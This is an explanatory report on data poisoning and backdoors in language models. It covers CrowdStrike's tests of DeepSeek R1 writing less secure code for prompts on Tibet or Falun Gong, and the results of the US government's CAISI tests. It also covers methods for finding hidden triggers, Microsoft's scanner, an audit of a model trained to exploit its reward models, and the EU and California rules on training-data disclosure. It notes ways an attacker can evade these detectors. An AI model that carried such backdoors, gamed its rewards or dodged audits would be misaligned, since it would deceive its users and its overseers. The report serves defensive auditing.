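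Repeated answers from the same model do not always contain the same errors. The model with the smallest dose of vaccine poison wrote harmful passages about 7 per cent of the time. If that risk applied equally and independently to every attempt at every question, taking a majority vote of five attempts would reduce the harmful share to about 0.3 per cent. If the model instead gave a false answer every time to 7 per cent of the questions, voting would change nothing. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, and a customer can get an idea of it by asking the same questions several times and checking whether the same ones get false answers each time.

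### How much independence a second model adds

A second model from another developer may not share the first one's poison. But most developers train on text from the same public web, so a falsehood that an attacker spread widely may be in both models. If the second model shared the cause of only 20 of the 100 false answers, it would miss 0.95 × 20 + 0.10 × 80 = 27 of them. That is far fewer than 78, but nearly three times the 10 that a fully independent checker would miss.

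Different brand names are therefore poor evidence that two models are independent. Both companies may have fine-tuned on the same purchased dataset, and the Phantom Transfer experiments showed that a preference can pass from one model family to another through harmless-looking answers. A backdoor that entered through one company's private data is less likely to be in both models.

The second model can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a test of nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions. A clean second model might similarly accept a poisoned answer written like a doctor's note. To reduce this risk, the customer could ask the second model the original question without showing it the first answer, and then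 compare the two answers.

An outside reference can be more independent than any model, but not completely independent. Most mentions of medical concepts in the Pile come from PubMed, which is also where the BIOS graph got its facts. A fraudulent paper in PubMed could therefore introduce the same error into both the model and the graph meant to correct it. The graph would still be a good check against a false article on an ordinary website, since that article would reach only the model.

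| Kind of poisoning | Knowledge graph | Comparing reasoning with answer | Training to spot triggers | Second model with different training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False medical fact, no trigger | Yes, if the graph covers it | No, if the reasoning starts from the same falsehood | No | Yes, unless it learned the same falsehood |
| Wrong dose | No | No | No | Yes, if it knows the right dose |
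| Backdoor that changes only the answer | Only if the answer makes a medical claim | Often | If the trigger looks odd | Often |
| Backdoor that adds a false step | Only if the answer makes a medical claim | Sometimes | If the trigger looks odd | Often |
| Preference for one company | No | No | No | Only over many answers |

The first four kinds of poisoning can produce an answer that someone can prove wrong. A preference for one company usually does not, because each recommendation may be reasonable by itself. To find it, a customer would have to ask both models the same few hundred questions and count how often each one recommends the company. Even then, the customer would know only that the models differ, and would still have to decide which one is biased.

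## DeepSeek: what tests reveal about training data that outsiders have not seen

Tests of a model's answers can expose a bias without showing how it got there. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models, but outsiders have not seen the training data. DeepSeek describes the pretraining text of V3-Base, from which it built its reasoning model R1, as "plain web pages and e-books", according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The company also acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have learned indirectly from models whose training data is private.

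### Less secure code for Tibet

R1 writes less secure code when the prompt mentions certain subjects that are politically sensitive in China, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The subjects include Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China has banned).

CrowdStrike, a US security company, gave R1 50 programming tasks on subjects such as databases, websites and cryptography. It varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives a model before the user's request. Some versions said that the code was for a bank or a hospital, and some added a place or a group. These details did not change the task, so they should not have affected the security of the code. R1 attempted each task five times with each of 121 versions, producing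 250 answers per version and 30,250 in total.

A language model rated each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person rated 85 of the answers as a check, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. Rating errors that are equally common in every version would make a real difference harder to see, but would not create a false one.

R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this 8.2 percentage point rise an increase of almost 50 per cent, which is a relative figure.

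Chance could explain part of the increase for Tibet. The Tibet figure corresponds to 68 of 250 answers, compared with about 48 at the normal rate of 19 per cent. The standard error of that normal rate is √(0.19 × 0.81 / 250), or 2.5 percentage points. If 120 versions all had the same true rate, the highest measured rate would typically be about 6 points above it by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for several sensitive words, but it gives no other rates and does not say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons. A pattern across several related words would be better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

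In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web application and included several of the sensitive words in the request. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but never wrote the code that checks who is logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see the users' data. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35 per cent of the sites stored passwords insecurely. A request for a football fan club's site also led to flaws, though much less serious ones.

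R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, sometimes after noting that the group was sensitive, and then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training rather than a filter in its app.

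### What the US government tested

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports three results that bear on security or bias:

- Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.
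- R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (wording intended to get around a model's refusals). The US models answered 8 per cent.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

None of these tests examined training data. The first two measured resistance to hostile input, which can be low even without poisoning if a developer did little safety training. The third test's results could reflect the text DeepSeek collected, the answers it chose for fine-tuning, or both. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the narrative rates for DeepSeek V3.1 as 5 per cent of answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese. Either source could explain that difference, because state-approved accounts probably make up more of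 the Chinese web than of the English one, but a developer could also concentrate its political training on Chinese.

A model from a second Chinese company, Moonshot AI, behaved similarly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, much like R1-0528, but with only 7 per cent in English. CAISI used a larger set of questions this time, so these rates are not comparable with the earlier ones. A pattern found in two companies' models is more likely to have a shared cause, such as Chinese law or Chinese web text, than to come from an attacker who got into one company's data.

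The US government has an interest in the outcome. In the September announcement, the commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Other researchers can repeat the tests because the weights are public.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers only the capability and cost of this newer model, but it contains one indirect hint about training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, they scored 44 and 60. A model does better on public questions if they were in its training data, which would explain the wider gap on the private test. But the two tests also require different skills, and CAISI does not claim that DeepSeek trained on the questions.

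### Planted, or a side effect?

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why R1's code got worse, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which may then have affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes how it behaves on unrelated tasks.

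A third possibility is that R1 picked up the association from ordinary web pages, without any political training. For example, code published alongside mentions of Tibet might be older or more amateurish. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| What to examine | Deliberate planting | Side effect of political training | Association from web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage at which the effect appears | Whichever stage the attacker poisoned | Only after fine-tuning | Already in V3-Base |
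| Kind of flaw | Probably one the attacker can exploit | Varied | Varied |
| Words that cause it | Those the attacker chose | Mainly subjects the model avoids | Any words that appear near poor code |
| Training examples | Sensitive words paired with insecure code | Refusals and approved political answers | Ordinary pages |

The published evidence weighs somewhat against deliberate planting. In CrowdStrike's example of a payment program for a Tibetan bank, the code was not valid PHP (a language for websites), and a saboteur gains little from a program that doesn't run. The effect was also small. R1's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19 to 27 per cent, whereas the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted produced the malicious command in about half of triggered attempts and almost never otherwise. However, a careful saboteur might prefer a small effect that looks accidental, so this argument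 is not decisive.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's answers. The smaller model showed much the same biases, often more strongly. The Llama model had not been pretrained on DeepSeek's web data, so the bias could apparently pass from one model to another through answers alone, though this doesn't show how R1 acquired it.

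Researchers could run two further tests without seeing the training data. They could give the same tasks to V3-Base, whose weights DeepSeek has also published. If V3-Base already wrote worse code when prompts mentioned Tibet, R1's later fine-tuning could not be the original cause. They could also compare the sensitive words with others that have bad associations but little to do with Chinese politics. CrowdStrike included "run by the Islamic State" among its prompts but does not report the result.

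In a more ambitious experiment, researchers would fine-tune a clean model on political refusals and approved answers, with no programming examples, and then measure the security of its code. If the code was less secure when prompts contained the sensitive words, that would show that political training can cause the effect, but not that it did so in R1. Only DeepSeek's training examples could show what caused it in R1, and proving intent would also require knowing who added those examples and why.

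### Searching for a trigger with queries

CrowdStrike could guess which words to try because Chinese censorship is well documented. An auditor looking for an arbitrary three-token trigger would have to search 10^15 possible phrases, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Trying each phrase once would take about 32 years at a million queries a second. Sending each one in a 20-token prompt would cost about $35 billion, excluding output tokens, at the price NIST lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro of $1.74 per million input tokens. If the backdoor works only some of the time, the auditor would need to try each phrase more than once.

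Testing can find a trigger that is a single token long. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tested ways of finding the triggers. In the simplest method, they added each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour followed. This took about 3.6 million prompts per model. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

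However, Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger on the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The experiment therefore shows that an auditor would recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. They also assumed the auditor knows what kind of harmful behaviour to look for. Some of their backdoors responded to a style of writing or to any discussion of a particular person, and an auditor cannot find such triggers by going through a vocabulary.

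Some poisoned models in the study also became easy to jailbreak in general, which Hughes and colleagues suggest treating as a warning sign of poisoning. R1-0528's 94 per cent jailbreak rate seems to fit, though weak safety training is a more ordinary explanation, and CAISI had no clean version of the model for comparison.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no observer with realistic computing power can detect through queries alone. The proof assumes the attacker controls training, so it does not show that an outsider could do the same by poisoning web pages.

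### Scanning the weights

An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the probability of a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues tried three such methods, which found general jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

Microsoft took a different approach with a scanner for open-weight models, announced in February 2026. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes the scanner, which relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation, which often makes it reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. It then picks out suspicious strings from this text as possible triggers.

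Next, the scanner tests what each candidate does inside the model. Microsoft found that a backdoored model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token, processes the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The trigger also reduces the output's entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is. A poem can open in many ways, but a trigger that forces one fixed reply makes each next token nearly certain. The scanner scores the candidates on these signs and returns a ranked list.

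Microsoft found that part of a trigger, or a corrupted version of it, often works, so a search doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In some models, a single token of the trigger is enough. For those models, a search could test 100,000 candidates instead of 10^15, which would also help an auditor who can only query the model.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor and raised no alarm for 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With so few clean models, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20 per cent. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that insert insecure code, which can take many forms.

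Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion, 48 times as many. A rise in vulnerable code from 19 to 27 per cent would also lower entropy far less than a fixed reply does. The scanner is thus poorly suited to detecting the behaviour that CrowdStrike reported, and a clean scan of R1 would be little evidence that the behaviour is absent.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), another research group tested how readily a backdoored model reveals its poisoned training data. The trigger was an obsession with a fictional series, which a user could express in many ways. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment tested the idea of sampling memorised text but left out the scanner's special markers and later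 steps.

An auditor may be able to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic calculated directly from the stored weights. Its top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models with fewer than a billion parameters. When the attacker trained the model to defeat the statistic, the statistic failed in both test cases, and the backdoor still worked every time. Someone who can only plant documents could not change the training procedure this way, but a dishonest developer could.

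An operator who has the weights can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple classifier detected almost perfectly when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, using their internal activations and no knowledge of the trigger. The experiments do not show that it would work as well on a backdoor the researchers had not planted themselves.

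### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Some poisoned models have no trigger that a scanner could reconstruct. An attacker may instead want a particular name or claim to appear whenever the model does one kind of task, such as writing verse. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for this by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. Their audit needs query access to both models and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but not the weights.

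The audit first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. It gives both models the same text and compares their probabilities for the next token, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

D ranges from 0, when the models agree exactly, to 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, D is about 0.10. The audit averages D over up to 30 prompts for each of 141 tasks and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

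Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so the second stage compares the two models' answers. It collects 90 answers from each model on every shortlisted task and searches for words or phrases that the base model never used. If one of these appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers, the audit reports poisoning.

Sun and colleagues tried this on 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The audit identified the right task in 56 of them. Many of the others had barely learned the planted behaviour. The audit identified the right task in 45 of the 53 models that showed the behaviour in at least 60 per cent of answers. It also did so in 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

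Suppose that 10 of 1,000 fine-tuned models are poisoned. At these rates, the audit would find about 5 of the 10 and flag about 33 clean models, so roughly one flagged model in seven would be poisoned. There would be few enough flagged models to investigate further, but a flag alone would be weak grounds for accusing a supplier.

The audit needs the comparison with the base model to avoid false alarms. When the researchers specified which task to examine but removed this comparison, the audit detected 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models, but it also raised an alarm in 96 of 430 tests on clean models. With the comparison in place, it raised none. The audit also depends on its list of tasks. When the poisoned task was missing from the list, it classed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. An attacker who varies the planted wording can also escape detection, because the second stage counts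 exact phrases.

Access to the weights alone did not help. The black-box method shortlisted the right task for 73 models, while two methods that compared the models' internal states with the base model's did so for 25 and 29. Comparing internal states found every poisoned task when the auditor also had clean models fine-tuned on the same tasks, but an auditor would rarely have those.

Sun and colleagues also ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 of their poisoned models that had no trigger. It flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each one contained fragments of the planted content. It flagged two of four models that had a trigger. Microsoft designed the scanner to detect triggers and warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, so these results don't contradict the company's.

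An auditor could use the same idea to compare DeepSeek's R1 with V3-Base. The comparison would be less clean than in these experiments because DeepSeek's training changed far more than a few tasks.

### When auditors also have the data

Marks and colleagues tested the value of greater access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward models that rated its answers during reinforcement learning, even by exploiting their known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

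This is the most direct comparison of levels of access, but it involved one model and only one team limited to queries. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. The training data also included documents that openly described the reward models' flaws, so a search of the data could reveal them. The poisoned answers in the Phantom Transfer experiments contained nothing so explicit, and audits of those models mostly failed to identify the planted preference when it depended on a trigger.

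| Question | Queries only | Queries and weights | Queries, weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat a particular subject differently? | Yes, with enough repeated questions | Yes, without the provider's filters in the way | Yes |
| Does it have a backdoor with an unknown trigger? | Only if someone guesses the trigger or a part that works | Sometimes, mainly if the response is fixed | Sometimes, also by finding the poisoned examples |
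| At which stage did it learn a behaviour? | Only by comparison with earlier versions | Only by comparison with earlier versions | Often |
| Did somebody intend it? | No | No | Sometimes, if records show who added the examples |

### What a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic can learn

A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic is in the same position as the team that failed. The customer cannot run Microsoft's scanner and usually has no access to the pretrained model behind the chatbot. A customer who fine-tunes a model through the provider's service can run Sun and colleagues' audit on the versions before and after fine-tuning, if the service returns token probabilities. But this audit tests only the customer's own examples.

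Still, a bias has to show itself in ordinary use to affect most customers, and a customer can test for that. CrowdStrike's main experiment required only prompts and answers. To detect a rise in vulnerable code from 19 to 27.2 per cent, a customer could work out the number of answers it needs with and without the suspect word:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / 0.082² ≈ 410

The first two numbers correspond to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With 250 answers per version, as in CrowdStrike's experiment, the chance of detection is only about 60 per cent. A customer testing 50 words would need about 900 answers for each, or 46,000 in total, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. The real number would be somewhat higher because repeated attempts at the same tasks are not fully independent, but a company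 could still afford the test.

The customer can narrow its tests by starting with its own prompts. A Tibetan charity can replace its name and location with neutral ones and compare the code it gets from each version. A bank can do the same with its competitors' names, or ask for the same recommendation in two languages. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough.

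A clean result applies only to prompts like those in the test. If none of 10,000 answers contains the harmful behaviour, the customer can be fairly confident that it occurs in less than 0.03 per cent of answers to such prompts. The result does not show how the model responds to a trigger that was not tested. Users may never type that trigger by accident, but an attacker could put it in an email or web page that the customer's agent reads.

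The customer also can't test the model separately from the service around it. CrowdStrike could attribute R1's refusals to the weights because it ran the model without DeepSeek's filters. If Claude or ChatGPT refused the same request, the cause might be the model's training, a hidden system prompt or a separate filter. A customer that repeats its tests after every update can detect a change in behaviour but has to ask the provider what caused it.

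## What OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others disclose about training data

A customer who finds a bias in a closed model usually has to ask the provider where the bias came from. Most large providers now publish something about their training data, partly because laws in Europe and California require it. But they rarely disclose whether they used a particular web page or how they screened the data they collected, which someone worried about poisoning needs to know.

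### How the companies score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Twenty of the questions concern training data, with twelve on how the company acquired it, three on how the company processed it, and five on properties such as size and languages. The average total was 40.69. DeepSeek's total is on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

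| Company | Total out of 100 | Data acquisition, out of 12 | Data properties, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all 13 | 41 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

OpenAI got one point out of 12 for data acquisition, even though it filled in the questionnaire itself. Anthropic did not submit a report, so the researchers compiled one from its public documents. It earned at most three points on the 34 questions about how it made its model, all for data acquisition, so it earned none for data processing, which would cover filtering. DeepSeek earned its point for data properties by stating how much data it used.

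The average had been 58 in 2024, but companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Some companies did stop disclosing some information, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

A good score on most of these questions would not help much against poisoning. The index covers the five largest sources of each kind of data, but 250 poisoned documents could come from anywhere. Two other questions are more useful, about whether any third party has direct access to the training data and whether the company describes it well enough for others to reproduce it. IBM earned both points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek earned neither. The scores apply to 2025 models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude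 4 and DeepSeek's R1), which all three companies have since replaced.

### The European form

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use an official form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

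The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can order corrections and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission checks the summary and can act on complaints or on warnings from a panel of independent experts, but it will not audit the training content itself.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what information goes on the form and how a large provider fills it in. OpenAI last updated the summary on 2 September 2026, the day before putting the model on the European market.

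| Part of the form | What OpenAI entered |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with no version |
| Data from partners and other third parties | Text, images, video and audio; no partner or dataset named |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site, such as "community and general-interest sites" |
| Users' data | Conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
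| Data generated by models | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, and unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" keyword rules, hash matching and classifiers |
| Other information about processing | Not applicable |

The form has no question about poisoning. Its one compulsory question about harmful content concerns illegal material, and a false statement about a vaccine or a boiler is usually legal. OpenAI could have described its protection against poisoning in the last field, but entered "N/A". Elsewhere it says it filtered the data "for quality and safety". That offers little reassurance, because quality filters let through many pages with planted comments in experiments by Graf and colleagues.

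Some of OpenAI's answers show where poison could enter. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can write text that may end up in the training data, unless OpenAI filters it out. Output from the unnamed third-party models is another possible route, because in the Phantom Transfer experiments a preference passed from one developer's model to another's through ordinary-looking answers. A customer who later learned that a certain model had been poisoned could not tell from this summary whether OpenAI had trained on its output.

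### Looking for one page in two summaries

A reader cannot tell from OpenAI's disclosures whether the company trained GPT-6 Astra on a particular article from the Pravda network. DFRLab found roughly 40,000 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2025. OpenAI says it used text from Common Crawl, so the training data could include any of these articles. But Common Crawl publishes new versions regularly, and OpenAI does not specify which ones it used, list the sites it removed, or publish its filters.

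OpenAI may also have collected the article directly. Its crawler, GPTBot, identifies itself when it visits a site, and OpenAI publishes the internet addresses it uses, so a website's owner can search the server's records for visits. A visit would show that OpenAI fetched the page, but not that it kept the page for training. If the records show no visit, OpenAI could still have obtained the text from Common Crawl or a partner. A customer has no access to these records because they belong to whoever runs the site.

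OpenAI says it crawled the web from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, and that "some data" was collected no later than 6 August 2026. A page that first appeared that September is therefore probably not in the original training set, though the wording does not strictly exclude later data. The 2013 starting date is odd, because OpenAI did not exist then and says in its Californian summary that it began collecting data in about 2018. It may have meant the age of the oldest pages, or included copies that others had made.

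Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, would be no more help to a reader. In August, the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, reviewed 38 summaries from different providers and found that none named the specific websites crawled. The group singles out Anthropic in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) because Reddit, the discussion site, had sued the company for allegedly copying users' comments to train Claude. The reviewers found no information in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had crawled, which is what a reader with a suspicious Reddit comment would most need to know.

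They also criticise Anthropic for writing that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which is the same ambiguity as in OpenAI's summary. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version they used. Adding this would be easy and useful, because anyone can check whether a given version contains a particular page. A reader could then establish either that the page was absent from that source, or that it was present and only the provider's filters could have kept that copy out of the training data.

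### How the summaries compare

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) develops a method for grading the summaries, and the AI Accountability Lab publishes the results. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries by early December 2026. Each graded summary has one mark for transparency and another for usefulness.

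| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

The marks mainly reflect how much an author or other rightsholder could learn, so they are only a rough guide for someone investigating poisoned data. They do show that a developer can fill in the form well, though the top marks went to small developers, who may have fewer lawsuits and commercial secrets to worry about.

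The lab also listed 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and four of IBM's Granite models, although IBM had come first in the transparency index a year earlier. Some of these summaries may exist, since the researchers often had to follow several links to find one, and a provider may consider one summary enough for several related models. According to the lab, the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied.

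The lab could not find a summary from DeepSeek in August, but DeepSeek had one by December. In the model card for V4, DeepSeek describes its data sources as "high-quality, large-scale, and diverse" and says it uses "publicly available information on the internet", which almost every developer of a large language model could say.

### California's law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data before they offer a generative AI system to Californians. It covers systems released since January 2022, and it also treats a company that substantially modifies another developer's model as a developer. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics a summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, the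 dates of collection, and whether the developer cleaned the data and why.

The question about cleaning comes closest to asking about protection against poisoning. OpenAI answers it in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* by saying that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' "performance and accuracy". The summary is a few paragraphs long, covers all of OpenAI's systems together and names no dataset. It is less informative than the European summary, which at least mentions Common Crawl.

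The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their summaries on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both summaries stop well short of describing individual datasets. The California law sets no penalty of its own, but Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

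Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing its AI data disclosure law. The suit relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, according to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals. xAI's main arguments are that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues because xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

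A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

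Even if California wins, the summaries might not become more detailed. The state's lawyers defend the law by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions. If the court upholds it for that reason, a summary as short as OpenAI's may be enough to comply.

### Why providers keep the details secret

xAI's central argument is commercial. Its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", the company wrote in its complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes. It later added that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what to collect. This is plausible for data that a company paid experts to write or found by long experiment. It is much weaker for Common Crawl, which every competitor already knows about. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that supports the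 law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secrets.

Wan and colleagues think that current copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data, and they note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one. A list of the pages used in training could serve as evidence in a later lawsuit. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether a training set contains their works, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). A service that answered such requests would also help defend against poisoning if anyone could submit a page to check.

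Privacy is a good reason to withhold some training data. OpenAI trains on users' conversations and acknowledges that its datasets may contain personal information, so releasing them in full could expose private details. But privacy is not a reason to withhold the names of public websites or the version numbers of a public archive.

Publication could also help attackers. Carlini and colleagues used the published links in image datasets to find expired domains to buy. If a provider listed all the sites it crawls, an attacker could similarly use the list to choose where to post. A list published after training is less dangerous because it comes too late to help anyone poison that model, but the provider will probably crawl many of the same sites for the next one.

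It is less clear how much an attacker would gain from knowing the filters. Feedback from the filters did not help Graf and colleagues get significantly more planted comments through, but those filters were not designed to recognise poison. An attacker with a copy of a filter made for that purpose could test each text against it before posting. A provider could avoid this risk by publishing only results, for example that its filters caught 180 of 200 planted documents of a certain kind. This would give customers some information about the protection while revealing little about how it works.

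Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google cited security when they declined to disclose some information. Both companies still described how they protect their model weights from theft, so they evidently believe a company can describe a defence in general terms without defeating it.

Critics also reply more broadly that outsiders find problems that developers miss or keep to themselves. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares a summary to the list of ingredients on food, and notes that the public learned about child abuse material in an image dataset only because researchers could inspect the dataset. That example supports more openness than AB 2013 requires, since no high-level summary would have revealed the material. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which has filed a brief supporting California, argues that the companies building these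 systems should not also decide what the public learns about them.

### What an open training set makes possible

The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes the training data of its OLMo models along with the weights. This data includes Dolma 3, the collection whose filters Graf and colleagues tested. Anyone can search the collection to check whether it contains a page, and researchers can run the filters on new text.

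The institute's OLMoTrace tool matches a model's answer to text in its training data. It looks for the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear verbatim in the training documents. It then discards common phrases, which would match thousands of unrelated pages, and shows the user the documents that contain the rest. The search takes seconds because the institute indexed the whole training set in advance.

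Suppose a user asks an OLMo model about boiler maintenance, and it answers that a safety valve "must be replaced after eighteen months of use". OLMoTrace highlights "replaced after eighteen months of use" and shows four training documents that contain the phrase. Three are about water filters, and the fourth is a comment on a plumbing forum by someone who sells valves. The user now has a reason to distrust the answer and can search for the commenter's name. If the same person has posted the claim on 300 other sites, a search of the full dataset can find those comments, and the developer can remove them before training the next model.

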